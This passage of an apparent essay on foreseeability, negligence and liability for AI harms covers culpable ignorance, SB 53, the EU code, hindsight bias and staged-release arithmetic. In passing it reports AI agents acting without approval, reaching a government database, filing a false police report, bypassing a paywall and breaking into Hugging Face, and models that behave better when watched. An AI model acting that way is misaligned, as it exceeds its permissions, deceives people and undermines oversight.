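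However, a range of expected values differs from an exact tie between donating and not donating, which one extra unit of benefit would break. In this example, raising the direct benefit by a third, from 60 to 80 units, gives an expected value between −40 and 120. The sign still depends on p, so the donor still doesn't know whether to give.

Greaves also considers the sceptical view that these cases are not special. On this view, a rational person would choose some value of p, perhaps 0.45, calculate an expected value of 40 and donate. She allows that it may be right. This method produces a decision, but someone who chose 0.3 would have been just as reasonable and would have kept the money.

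### Replies, and doubts about them

Tyler Cowen replies in *The Epistemic Problem Does Not Refute Consequentialism* (2006) that we should pursue very large short-run benefits even if our estimates of the long run vary enormously. He adds that the objection depends on our having no idea at all about the major consequences of our acts, so even a slight idea weakens it.

In the example, the worst expected value of the indirect effects is −120, when p is 0.2. A direct benefit of more than 120 units would therefore make donating better at every probability in the range. This works if the direct benefit can grow while the indirect effects stay the same. But preventing a famine affects the future population far more than preventing one death does. If both kinds of effect become 100 times larger, the sign of the total expected value depends on p in the same way as before. Cowen's reply is strongest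 for large benefits that we have no particular reason to connect with large changes later.

Another reply is that effects fade with time. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Christian Tarsney models an attempt to improve the far future in which later events may wipe out its effects. For example, a reform may survive for a century, then fall to a war that would have destroyed its alternative too. Greaves's example of remote effects that keep growing doesn't defeat this argument, because those effects have no predictable direction and so add nothing to expected value. Tarsney is concerned with effects whose direction we have some reason to predict.

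Suppose the indirect effects, whether good or bad, are worth 4 units a year until some later event erases them. If the chance of erasure is r each year, their expected total is 4/r, so an annual chance of 2 per cent gives the 200 units used above. The table shows the expected value of donating at other rates of erasure.

| Annual chance of erasure | p = 0.2 | p = 0.35 | p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
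| 1% | −180 | −60 | +140 |
| 2% | −60 | 0 | +100 |
| 5% | +12 | +36 | +76 |

If the effects fade at 5 per cent, donating is worthwhile on every probability in the range, but at 1 per cent the disagreement is worse than before. Fading can therefore resolve cluelessness only if the donor has good reason to think the effects fade quickly. Few people could say whether the right figure for a change in population is 5 per cent or 1 per cent. Tarsney found that the case for prioritising the far future can survive fading, though it may then depend on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits.

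Andreas Mogensen's *Maximal Cluelessness* compares the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets, with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children. The first plainly does more good in the short run. But Mogensen argues that a reasonable person's range of probabilities about the long run may be so wide that neither charity is better on all of them. The liberal rule permits either choice in such a case, even for someone who cares only about doing the most good. Most people find this very hard to believe, which may be evidence against using ranges of probabilities, against the liberal rule, or against judging charities by all their effects, however distant.

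Anthony DiGiovanni gives a further reason for doubt, which he calls unawareness. A probability calculation covers only the possibilities someone has thought of, and nobody has thought of most of the ways the distant future could go. The argument for balance in the old lady's case doesn't show that these missing possibilities balance, because it relied on comparing pairs of stories and finding them equally plausible, and we cannot compare stories we have never imagined. Unawareness is a good reason to doubt confident estimates of total effects, but a less convincing reason to ignore what we do know, because it affects every alternative, including doing nothing.

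Greaves ends by noting that ordinary decisions, such as choosing a career, having children or raising taxes, also have further consequences that might be very good or very bad, with no agreed way to weigh them. Yet people make these decisions using their judgment, and we would worry about someone who was paralysed by them. She leaves open whether donors are wrong to feel so troubled by cluelessness or the structure she describes does not fully explain what troubles them.

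The cluelessness argument is strongest against claims that an act will make the whole future better or worse. It is much weaker against a claim that identifiable people will react in a particular way over the next few years. In 2022, someone could have had good reason to expect Google to respond to ChatGPT without having any idea whether ChatGPT would make the world better by the year 3000.

### Which reactions are easier to foresee

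Google's response was predictable, even to outsiders, mainly because its incentives were well known. The company earned most of its money from advertising beside search results, and a chatbot that gave direct answers threatened that business. Google also had the staff, computers and research to build one.

Forecasting is also easier when only a few organisations matter. Perhaps half a dozen companies could have built a serious rival to ChatGPT in 2022, and a forecaster could consider each one. The effect on young workers depends on millions of employers, along with interest rates, universities and the young people themselves. Having so many employers does little to make the forecast easier, because they compete for staff and watch each other's costs, so their decisions aren't independent.

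Forecasters can use precedent to estimate some second-order effects. OpenAI could have learned from GPT-2, which several groups copied within months, that a striking demonstration attracts imitators. Since ChatGPT, any company that launches a clearly better product has had reason to expect its rivals to rush to match it. But a precedent is useful only if the circumstances are similar. Google's rush to respond to ChatGPT in 2023 tells us little about how a government would react to a model that could break into its computers.

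Forecasts also become less reliable with each extra step. If each step in a three-step chain of reactions has an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before, the chance of the whole chain is 0.8³, or about 51 per cent. With five steps it is about 33 per cent. A developer can often predict a rival's next launch reasonably well, but is less able to predict which safety tests the rival will cut to make that launch, and can hardly predict what law a legislature might pass after the resulting accident.

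These conditions explain why the rival's reaction was easier to foresee than the insurers' in the earlier example of a laboratory with a model that finds software flaws. The rival was one of a handful of companies, and it had an obvious motive and a record of reacting to launches. The insurers also had a motive, but the laboratory knew of no similar case.

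## The duty to find out

A laboratory may know of no case in which a new technology led insurers to withdraw cover, but it could ask an insurer. If it never asks, and insurers later withdraw cover because of its release, it can truthfully say that it did not foresee this. Whether that is a good excuse depends on how much reason it had to ask and how easy asking would have been.

### Actual and constructive knowledge

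A company has actual knowledge of a danger if the people who act for it know about it. Negligence usually requires only constructive knowledge, which means that those people would have learned of the danger if they had made reasonable inquiries. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), a case about a diet drug, the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug with "actual or constructive knowledge" that nobody should take it. Ramakrishnan cites the decision to show that releasing a product at all can be negligent.

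Courts usually require more, typically conscious disregard of a known risk, before they award punitive damages, which punish the defendant instead of compensating the victim. But in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court held that defendants can count as knowing a fact if they believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it, which lawyers call wilful blindness.

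In 1928 two tugs towing coal barges ran into a gale off New Jersey, and two of the barges sank. Radio forecasts had predicted the storm, but neither tug had a working receiver, and few tug owners supplied them at the time. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable anyway. The captains could not have known about the storm once they were at sea, but the owner was at fault for not giving them a way to find out.

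A manufacturer may also have to discover dangers that nobody yet knows about. Clarence Borel installed insulation containing asbestos for 33 years and became fatally ill. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court held the manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert. They had to keep up with research and test their own products, with more testing for more dangerous products.

Nobody can investigate everything. Hand's formula for precautions suggests a rough limit. Let C be the cost of an inquiry, p the chance that it reveals a danger, L the expected loss if the danger remains, and R the cost of removing it. The inquiry is worth making if

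C < p × (L − R).

Suppose a test costs $1 million and has a 20 per cent chance of revealing a flaw that would cause $50 million of harm and cost $20 million to repair. The test is worth 0.2 × ($50 million − $20 million), or $6 million, so skipping it would be unreasonable. If the chance of finding the flaw were only 1 per cent, the test would be worth $300,000, and the developer could reasonably skip it. The developer has to estimate this chance before running the test, so early warnings, such as the testers' unease about the GPT-4o update, matter a great deal.

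### Culpable ignorance

Holly Smith's *Culpable Ignorance* (1983) examines the moral side of the problem. In her main example, a doctor gives a premature baby too much oxygen, which damages its eyes. He does not know of the danger, but he would have if he had read the latest issue of his medical journal. Smith separates the earlier failure to learn, which she calls the benighting act, from the harmful act the person later does in ignorance.

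Almost everyone agrees that the doctor was wrong to neglect the journal. Philosophers disagree about whether he is also to blame for the treatment. Smith was inclined to think he is not, because he was trying to help the baby and had no bad motive. Suppose another doctor neglected the same journal but happened to have no premature patients that month. If the treatment itself adds blame, the first doctor is more to blame than the second only because he was unlucky.

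Others compare the doctor to a drunk driver. The driver may be unable to drive safely by the time he hits someone, but people blame him for the collision because he chose to drink. In the same way, the doctor may be to blame for the injury because he neglected the journal, at least if he could have foreseen that falling behind might lead him to hurt a patient.

Gideon Rosen, in *Skepticism about Moral Responsibility* (2004), uses this reasoning to question blame in general. If ignorance excuses unless the person is to blame for it, we have to ask whether the doctor knew that he ought to read the journal. If he didn't, we have to ask whether he was to blame for that ignorance, and so on. He is to blame only if at some point he knowingly did wrong, and often we can't be confident that he did. William FitzPatrick replies in *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance* (2008) that people can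 be to blame for ignorance they could reasonably have been expected to correct, if they failed to correct it because of faults such as arrogance, laziness or lack of curiosity.

FitzPatrick's answer seems the better one for companies, which can set up procedures that don't rely on individual curiosity. The dispute also matters less for AI developers than for the doctor, who did not know there was anything to learn. A developer's staff usually know which tests they have skipped, so if they release the model anyway, they knowingly risk harms that those tests might have revealed.

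### Unpredictability as a design choice

Developers often say that nobody can fully explain or predict what a large model will do. Abungu argues in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* that this is largely the result of their own choices. Engineers simplify problems by leaving details out, which computer scientists call abstraction. The designer of a coffee machine specifies that water and beans go in and coffee comes out, and ignores where the beans come from. According to Abungu, AI developers similarly ignore whether anyone can understand how a model reaches its answers. They train networks with billions of interacting parameters because these perform better than decision trees or written rules, which people can inspect. They also let models find their own ways of earning a reward instead of specifying every step. Because developers make these choices for accuracy, efficiency and commercial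 success, he thinks they should bear the losses that result from the unpredictability, rather than the people their agents injure.

Abungu considers three objections. The first is that opacity comes from the complexity of the systems, not from anyone's decision to ignore it. He answers that developers chose to build systems of that complexity. The second is that AI companies spend heavily on interpretability research, which tries to explain how models work internally. He regards this as an attempt to repair a problem they created by putting performance first. The third is that the whole industry builds models this way. Abungu points out that an industry's customs can fall short of reasonable care, as they did in the tug owner's case.

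His answer to the complexity objection is the least convincing. No decision tree can write software or hold a conversation, so a developer that wanted such a product could not have chosen an inspectable design instead. The developer did choose to build the product, and that may be a good reason to make it pay for injuries, as the owner of an explosives store does. But this reason applies even to injuries no one could have predicted, so it supports strict liability at least as well as it supports a looser test of foreseeability.

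The argument works better for autonomy. A developer can decide whether an agent needs approval before it deletes files, which networks it can reach and whether anyone reads its logs. These controls make the agent somewhat slower and less convenient to use, but they don't require a different kind of model. They also let the developer predict more of what the agent might do, so a developer that removes them has little excuse for being surprised by the agent's actions.

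Unpredictability may be a rare defence in court. Ramakrishnan found no case in which a developer, when sued over a model's dangerously misaligned behaviour, had argued that the behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. The developers said instead that they had taken reasonable precautions. He thinks a company would risk punitive damages if it admitted releasing a dangerous model whose behaviour it could not control.

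### The foreseeability paradox

*The Foreseeability Paradox* (Rane, 2026) begins with people who use or encounter AI systems. People predict each other's behaviour from shared experience and tend to assume that anyone who speaks fluently also has common sense. These habits mislead them about AI. An image classifier that seemed to recognise wolves had learned to recognise snow, which was in the background of most of its training photographs of wolves. When Anthropic put its model Claude in charge of an office vending machine, Claude stocked it with tungsten cubes.

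Rane concludes that it is unreasonable to expect ordinary people to foresee harmful AI behaviour. Developers have the access, computers and expertise to discover much more of it, but they gain little by testing thoroughly and publishing bad results. The paradox in her title is that the people best able to foresee the harm have the least incentive to try.

She proposes four presumptions. Regulators would presume that people will mistakenly credit AI systems with human qualities, and that developers need incentives to test for dangers and share what they find. Courts would presume that AI behaves less predictably than people do, and that nobody should use it for decisions that have a significant chance of harming someone.

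A developer could rebut the courts' presumptions by publishing a detailed analysis of how its model behaves and fails, and by having independent testers try the model on a representative sample of its real uses. Outsiders would need to be able to check the data and code, in confidence if necessary. Each new use of the model would need a fresh review. Rane's example of the danger is a tool that its makers designed for bail decisions and later sold for use in sentencing.

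She shows how the presumptions would work by imagining a self-driving car that kills a jaywalking pedestrian. The pedestrian would have no duty to foresee that software might be driving or that it might not account for jaywalking. If the company wanted to blame the pedestrian, it would have to show that it had given enough warning, perhaps with a visible label on the car. It would have to produce its test results to defend the car's behaviour.

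Her real example is an Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Rane says the precise cause is still unclear because nobody knows exactly what the system had learned. But the US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the system's design did not account for jaywalking pedestrians, and criticised Uber's procedures for assessing safety risks. An ordinary review could have revealed this problem without any new insight into neural networks. The case supports Rane's demand for testing better than it supports her view that AI is mysterious.

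Rane also says, wrongly, that the makers of the main closed models reveal none of their testing. OpenAI has published system cards since at least GPT-4, and in its answer to the Raine lawsuit it cited its public safety results as evidence of care. A fairer complaint is that the companies choose what to test and publish, and outsiders can rarely check the results. None of OpenAI's launch tests for the GPT-4o update measured sycophancy, so publishing all of them would not have revealed the problem. The independent tests of real uses that Rane demands would have been more likely to reveal it.

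The presumption against using AI where it could hurt people is harder to defend, because human drivers kill pedestrians too. Keeping self-driving cars off the road until their makers have gathered enough evidence would save lives if the cars are more dangerous than human drivers, but more people would die if the cars are safer. A court could instead require the company to show how its car compares with a competent driver.

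Juries can also divide fault between the user and the developer. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, Tesla argued that the driver should have intervened to stop a fatal crash. The jury assigned two-thirds of the fault to the driver and one-third to Tesla, which doesn't fit Rane's claim that it found Tesla's argument unconvincing.

### When ignorance is cheaper

Ramakrishnan warns that lawsuits can make the problem worse. A developer that investigates a risk may later be able to prove that it was careful, but the investigation also creates evidence that the model can cause the harm and that the developer knew, which exposes the developer to punitive damages. Makers of drugs, cars and chemicals face a similar temptation not to investigate, but regulators can order them to test their products. AI developers in the United States face much weaker requirements.

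The earlier example shows how this could affect a decision. Suppose the test always finds the flaw if it exists, and the developer always repairs it. Testing then costs $1 million plus a 20 per cent chance of a $20 million repair, or $5 million on average. Without the test, the average harm is $10 million, but the developer pays only if victims win in court.

| | Average cost to everyone | Developer's cost if victims win 30% of the time | Developer's cost if victims win 90% of the time |
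|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and repairs | $5 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| Does not test | $10 million | $3 million | $9 million |

If victims usually lose because they cannot show what the developer should have known, the developer saves $2 million by not testing, at a much larger cost to everyone else. The doctrine of constructive knowledge is meant to correct this by treating the developer as knowing what a reasonable test would have shown. If courts apply it reliably, victims win more often, and once they win more than half the time, testing costs the developer less than not testing.

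However, victims also have to prove that the model caused their injury, and constructive knowledge does not help with that. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a criminal who uses a model in a cyberattack. If the developer published the weights, it has no logs of the attack, so the riskier form of release can leave victims with less evidence. Strict liability would not solve this problem, because it removes the need to prove carelessness but not causation. If victims could trace only 30 per cent of their injuries to the model, the figures in the third column would be the same.

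Some politicians expect liability to have the opposite effect. According to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, senators from both parties want to impose civil and criminal liability on the makers and users of advanced models, arguing that this would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents. They and Ramakrishnan may both be right, because liability can encourage a developer to fix the dangers it already knows about while discouraging it from looking for others. Ramakrishnan's warning is a prediction based on incentives and experience with other products, and nobody has measured how much testing AI companies have avoided because of liability.

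Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could make a liable developer pay extra if it had failed to look for harmful incidents, disclose them, or hire independent investigators. After a catastrophe, directors who had not hired such investigators might have to pay compensation personally. These penalties would make ignorance more expensive, but they would apply only after someone had been hurt and won a lawsuit. He doubts they would be enough and wants the law to require developers to investigate beforehand.

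### Turning foresight into procedure

Such rules let a regulator act on the failure to inquire, which Smith called the benighting act, without waiting for an injury. California adopted some in the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of property damage. The definition covers incidents in which a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or evades the control of its developer or user. It also covers incidents in which a model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft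 if a human did it. It excludes risks from information publicly available in much the same form from sources other than foundation models.

The main duties fall on developers with annual revenues above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Each must publish and follow a framework that explains how it tests for capabilities that could create a catastrophic risk, and how it reviews the results before releasing a model or using it extensively internally. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from internal use. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

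A developer that looks carelessly for risks and finds none could benefit from the word "foreseeable." The act partly prevents this by requiring developers to disclose their methods and by forbidding materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But each developer writes its own framework, and the act requires no particular test. The thresholds are also high, including $1 billion in damage. The break-in at Hugging Face was a cyberattack by unsupervised agents, but nothing in the published accounts suggests damage anywhere near that amount.

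The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is more specific about how to look for risks. Companies can choose to sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers the most advanced models and requires signatories to always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also list other possible systemic risks, using what they know about the model, similar models, and past incidents and near misses. For each risk they identify, they develop scenarios of how it could lead to harm.

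Signatories then test the model and gather evidence from sources such as research literature, incident databases, forecasts and interviews with experts. The code also mentions open-ended testing meant to reveal unexpected behaviour. This is a sensible way to search for harms that nobody has listed, though no one can say in advance how much testing is enough. Signatories report their findings to the EU's AI Office when they put the model on the market.

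The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies after someone has been harmed. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Victims have to prove that the product was defective and caused their injury, but not that the maker was careless. The maker can escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge. The relevant period includes any time the product was under the maker's control, so a developer that hosts its own model cannot rely only on what people knew at launch. Member states may exclude this defence in some circumstances.

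The developer's actual knowledge is irrelevant to the defence. In 1997, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on similar wording in the old directive that the standard is the most advanced knowledge available, provided it was accessible. The court's adviser in the case contrasted research in an international English-language journal with a study published in Chinese in a local journal in Manchuria, which a European manufacturer might reasonably miss. The defence also depends on what it was possible to discover, so a developer probably cannot use it if it did not try existing methods for finding the flaw.

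In *A v. National Blood Authority* (2001), an English judge had to decide how the old defence applied to a known danger. Patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions when doctors knew that some blood was infected but could not tell which bags. The judge held that the defence was unavailable once the risk was known. If courts read the new directive the same way, a developer that knows its model sometimes encourages suicidal users could not rely on the defence by arguing that nobody could have predicted which conversation would go wrong. But courts would still have to decide how specifically to describe the defect. Every large model sometimes behaves unexpectedly, and if that counted as a known defect, the defence would cover almost nothing.

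The directive compensates individuals for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm and some losses of property and data. A company in Hugging Face's position could not claim under it.

### Earlier events as notice

A person has notice of a danger once something happens that would lead a reasonable person to investigate or take precautions. The first crash into the Los Angeles telephone booth, for example, gave notice that another could happen. Notice can also come from an alarm, a complaint, a rival's accident or a news report, and each makes a harm easier to foresee from then on.

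*Doe v. OpenAI*, filed in April 2026, concerns whether OpenAI had notice of the risk from one user. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* quotes the plaintiff's allegations, which no court has yet tested. She says that GPT-4o reinforced her former boyfriend's delusions, and that he used it to write false psychological reports about her and sent them to her family, friends and clients. In August 2025, OpenAI's automated system allegedly flagged him for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and closed his account. She alleges that an employee reviewed the account the next day, decided the closure was a mistake and restored it, although it contained conversations with titles such as "Violence list expansion".

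In November 2025 she reported him to OpenAI. According to the complaint, the company called her report "extremely serious and troubling" and promised to act, but did nothing. The police arrested him in January 2026, and prosecutors charged him with assault with a deadly weapon and with communicating bomb threats. A court found him incompetent to stand trial.

Her November report is stronger evidence of notice than the August alarm. The alarm concerned weapons, while the harm she describes is mainly harassment and threats. OpenAI may also be able to show that most such alarms are false. Her report identified the user, the victim and the kind of harm, and OpenAI could have taken an obvious precaution. If her account is accurate, OpenAI had actual knowledge of what she told it and constructive knowledge of whatever it would have found by reading the conversations.

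Whether it owed her a duty is less certain. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the Supreme Court of California held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a person their patient seriously threatens. That duty came from the therapists' relationship with the patient, and courts have not yet settled whether a chatbot company has a similar relationship with its users.

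Other events have given notice of the risks of AI agents in general. In March 2026 Meta confirmed that an internal agent had posted technical advice without its user's approval, and that an employee who followed the advice accidentally gave colleagues access to data they were not authorised to see. Four nonprofit groups give more examples in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, filed in San Francisco on 12 November 2026. Citing news reports, they say that an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database, that an Anthropic model sent a false report to the Philadelphia police, and that Claude got round a paywall to reach vote-count data in Georgia.

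Because these reports are public, they give notice to every developer of similar agents, but only from the date each was published. Reports from September and October are not evidence of what OpenAI should have known in early July, when it restarted the evaluation that led to the break-in at Hugging Face.

The groups are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reports their central allegation, that the companies knowingly created technology that poses catastrophic risks. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that the groups accuse the companies of business practices that create a public nuisance. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models, according to the Associated Press report in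 Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. They do not seek damages for a past injury. Meta declined to comment, and the other companies did not immediately respond.

Much of the groups' evidence that the companies foresaw harm comes from the companies' own statements. The groups quote Sam Altman saying in 2015 that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world", and Dario Amodei putting the chance that things go very badly at about 25 per cent. They also cite Anthropic's statement to investors, two days before the lawsuit, that an AI catastrophe might be too large for the entire insurance industry to cover.

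These statements make it hard for the companies to claim they never considered catastrophe. They are much weaker evidence that any particular release was careless, because the only precaution "AI may end the world" suggests is not building it. That is the remedy the groups want, so the statements are more useful to them than to someone suing over a specific injury. If the groups win mainly by using candid warnings against the people who gave them, other executives may learn to keep their fears to themselves, which is another form of the problem Ramakrishnan describes.

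Lawsuits also give a company notice of possible harms to investigate, even if the allegations turn out to be false. Hindustan Times reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others.

### Judging foresight after the event

Anyone who reads a list of warnings after a disaster will probably overestimate how clear the warnings were. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). He gave people short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, with four possible outcomes. He told some people nothing about the result and told each of the others that a particular outcome had occurred. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the account.

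People who did not know the result gave a British victory an average probability of about 34 per cent, while those who believed the British had won put it at about 57 per cent. Knowing the outcome also changed which facts people considered relevant. In a further experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the result, but they still overestimated its probability.

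Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested how hindsight affects judgments of negligence in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995). Their case resembled the Buffalo River one. A city had to decide whether to pay someone to watch a drawbridge in winter, a precaution that might prevent a flood. One group of participants considered the question in advance, as if at an administrative hearing, and 24 per cent favoured the precaution. Another group considered equivalent evidence as if at a trial, after a flood had damaged a neighbouring property, and 57 per cent found the city negligent for not taking it. A third group also judged the case after the flood, but was told to resist hindsight and think of other ways events could have turned out. The instructions made practically no difference, as 56 per cent of this group found the city negligent.

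It is reasonable to raise a risk estimate somewhat after an accident. Suppose experts think a model's annual chance of causing a certain accident is either 1 per cent or 10 per cent, with both equally plausible. Their average estimate is 5.5 per cent. If the accident happens within a year, the higher figure becomes ten times as plausible as the lower, and the average rises to about 9.2 per cent. It would still be unfair to judge the developer's earlier decision by the new figure.

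Jurors' hindsight bias may be a particular risk for AI developers, since few jurors know how often agents misbehave harmlessly. In *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, Monroy warns that jurors may treat an AI system's unexpected behavior as a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, and advises companies to document their risk controls.

A dated record made before release can show what the developer knew, which tests it ran or skipped, and why it rejected a precaution. It is most useful if it gives probabilities and if an outsider holds a copy that the developer cannot alter. SB 53 and the EU code will produce some of these records because they require developers to publish or submit their assessments around the time of release. A record can also count against the developer. For example, if its staff wrote in May that an agent might reach the internet, the developer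 cannot claim in July that nobody had thought of it.

Records will not remove hindsight bias, however. Kamin and Rachlinski's participants at the imaginary trial had the evidence available before the flood, and most still found the city negligent. A record may help more if it contains a judgment by an independent expert who did not yet know the outcome. Keeping records of many decisions, including those that led to no harm, also helps. If a developer gave each of 100 independent harms a 2 per cent chance, about two should occur, so one accident would not indicate carelessness. If ten occurred, its estimates were almost certainly too low.

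A developer can still abuse its records by listing every imaginable harm, so that no one can accuse it of missing any. But an honest record can also hurt a developer in court. A jury that reads "2 per cent chance of a fatal injury" may punish the company for having known, while a rival that wrote nothing leaves the jury with less evidence. Rane suggests that, in exceptional or low-risk cases, regulators could protect developers from liability if the developers volunteer information about the dangers of their systems. Such protection would have to exclude a developer whose own records show that it found a serious danger and released the model without addressing it.

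## Deciding whether to release

A developer has to decide whether to release a capability with much of the evidence missing, however carefully it investigates. David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) explains why that evidence tends to arrive late. People cannot easily predict a technology's effects until it is in wide use, but by then businesses and customers depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Writers on technology policy call this problem Collingridge's dilemma.

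Open weights are the extreme case because developers lose control of a model just as they start to learn how others will use it. Collingridge advised limiting the damage from early mistakes by introducing a technology in small steps, keeping it easy to alter, and learning quickly. Staged release applies this advice to AI. It works if harms appear early and on a small scale, but a developer often cannot be sure of either.

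### The precautionary and proactionary principles

The precautionary principle holds that people should guard against serious harms before anyone has proved they will occur. Under the best-known version, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments facing threats of serious or irreversible damage should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures to protect the environment. Stricter versions forbid innovators to go ahead until they can show that a technology is safe.

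The best objection to strict versions of the precautionary principle is that they forbid everything, because restrictions create risks too. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made this argument in *Laws of Fear* (2005). A strict version would bar a laboratory from releasing a tool for finding software flaws until it proved that no criminal would misuse it. By the same reasoning, it would bar the laboratory from withholding the tool until it proved that no hospital would suffer a break-in the tool would have prevented. The Rio Declaration's version escapes this objection because it only stops people from using uncertainty as an excuse to delay precautions, but it gives little idea of how much precaution is enough.

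The philosopher Max More proposed the proactionary principle in reply. He noted that hardly anyone understood the most important inventions when they first appeared, and concluded that the freedom to innovate deserves protection. Under his principle, people who want a restriction should have to justify it, account for the benefits it would prevent, and keep it in proportion to the size and probability of the harm.

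The evidence More asks for may come only from the harm itself. That is acceptable when the harm is bearable and the developer can withdraw the product. But if published weights turn out to help criminals, nobody can recall them. More's point about inventions also applies to harms, since people who cannot foresee a technology's main benefits probably cannot foresee its main harms either.

The moderate forms of the two principles both require people to weigh the downsides of acting against those of holding back. They differ over who has to provide evidence when there is little of it. It seems reasonable for this to depend on whether the developer can reverse the decision. Someone who objects to a small trial on the developer's own servers should have to give a reason, while a developer that wants to publish a model's weights should have to show why the risk is acceptable.

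Critics of precaution often say that it leads to false alarms. In a review published by the European Environment Agency in 2013, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 alleged false alarms and judged that only four really were false. One was the swine flu scare of 1976, when the American government vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came, and stopped after some of them developed a paralysing nerve disorder. The other three concerned the sweetener saccharin, irradiated food and a maize disease. In most of the remaining cases, Hansen and Tickner thought that the risk was real, that scientists had not yet settled the question, or that governments had never acted on the alarm.

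Four out of 88 is about 4.5 per cent, but this does not measure how often warnings turn out to be false, because Hansen and Tickner started with warnings that somebody had already called false, not with a sample of all warnings. Their total also depends on how they classified unsettled cases. A critic who thinks a warning has failed if nobody has confirmed it after decades would count more than four. A genuine risk also does not justify every precaution against it, because a precaution's drawbacks may outweigh its benefits. The review shows that people dismiss warnings too quickly, but it is much weaker evidence that precautions have few drawbacks.

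### A limited release of the flaw-finding model

The laboratory that built a model for finding software flaws can do better than follow a slogan if it is willing to put numbers on its uncertainty. The numbers here are purely illustrative. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that releasing the model does 1,000 units of harm, and a 90 per cent chance that it brings 60 units of benefit. Releasing it now is worth

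0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −46.

The laboratory could instead give the model to a limited group first. The delay reduces the benefit by 5 units if the model is beneficial, and the limited stage exposes the world to 5 per cent of the harm, or 50 units, if the model is harmful. The laboratory then goes ahead with the wider release unless it discovers the danger.

| Plan | Result if the model is harmful (10%) | Result if it is beneficial (90%) | Expected value |
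|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | −1,000 | +60 | −46 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Limited stage that always reveals the danger | −50 | +55 | +44.5 |
| Limited stage that reveals it half the time | −525 on average | +55 | −3 |

If d is the chance that the limited stage reveals a danger that exists, the plan is worth

0.9 × 55 − 0.1 × [50d + 1,000(1 − d)] = 95d − 50.5,

which is zero when d is about 53 per cent. The limited stage is better than releasing now if d is above about 5 per cent, so almost any staged plan looks responsible beside an immediate launch. But it is better than never releasing only if d is above 53 per cent.

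A limited stage that shows no sign of harm can also mislead the laboratory. When d is 50 per cent, three months without such a sign would reduce the chance that the model is harmful from 10 to about 5.3 per cent. Widening access would then risk the remaining 950 units of harm for 55 of benefit, which is worth about +2, so the laboratory would go ahead. Yet the plan as a whole was worth −3, because the limited stage itself carried an expected harm of 5 units. Before starting the limited stage, the laboratory therefore has to ask whether that stage is likely to reveal anything.

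The answer depends heavily on the guessed chance of harm. If it were 5 per cent instead of 10, releasing immediately would be worth +7, and few people could say which figure is right for a new kind of model. Developers can also change the chance. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, objects to treating AI risk as a roll of dice because the odds depend on developers' safeguards, training and willingness to hold a model back. Suppose the laboratory could block the most dangerous uses, and this reduced the benefit from 60 to 50 units and the chance of harm from 10 to 2 per cent. Releasing the restricted model immediately would then be worth 0.98 × 50 − 0.02 × 1,000, or +29.

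A staged release helps only against harms that appear during the limited stage. The overload of volunteer maintainers would probably appear then, because even a few hundred customers can send a great many reports. The hospital break-in probably would not appear if the first customers are banks and software companies that the laboratory has checked, because the criminals would be outside that group. Months without a crime would then be almost no evidence of what criminals would do with access.

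Several other kinds of harm can go undetected during a limited release. There is too little use to reveal failures that happen once in 10 million uses. Slow harms, such as the loss of junior jobs or growing dependence on a chatbot, take longer than a few months to appear. Some misuse depends on many users imitating one another, which is how Grok's images multiplied. A criminal with access will hide what he is doing, and a model that recognises tests may behave better while closely observed.

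A rival may react to the announcement alone, so most of the harm from a race could occur during the limited stage. The assumption that this stage exposes the world to only 5 per cent of the harm would then be wrong.

### Claude Mythos Preview

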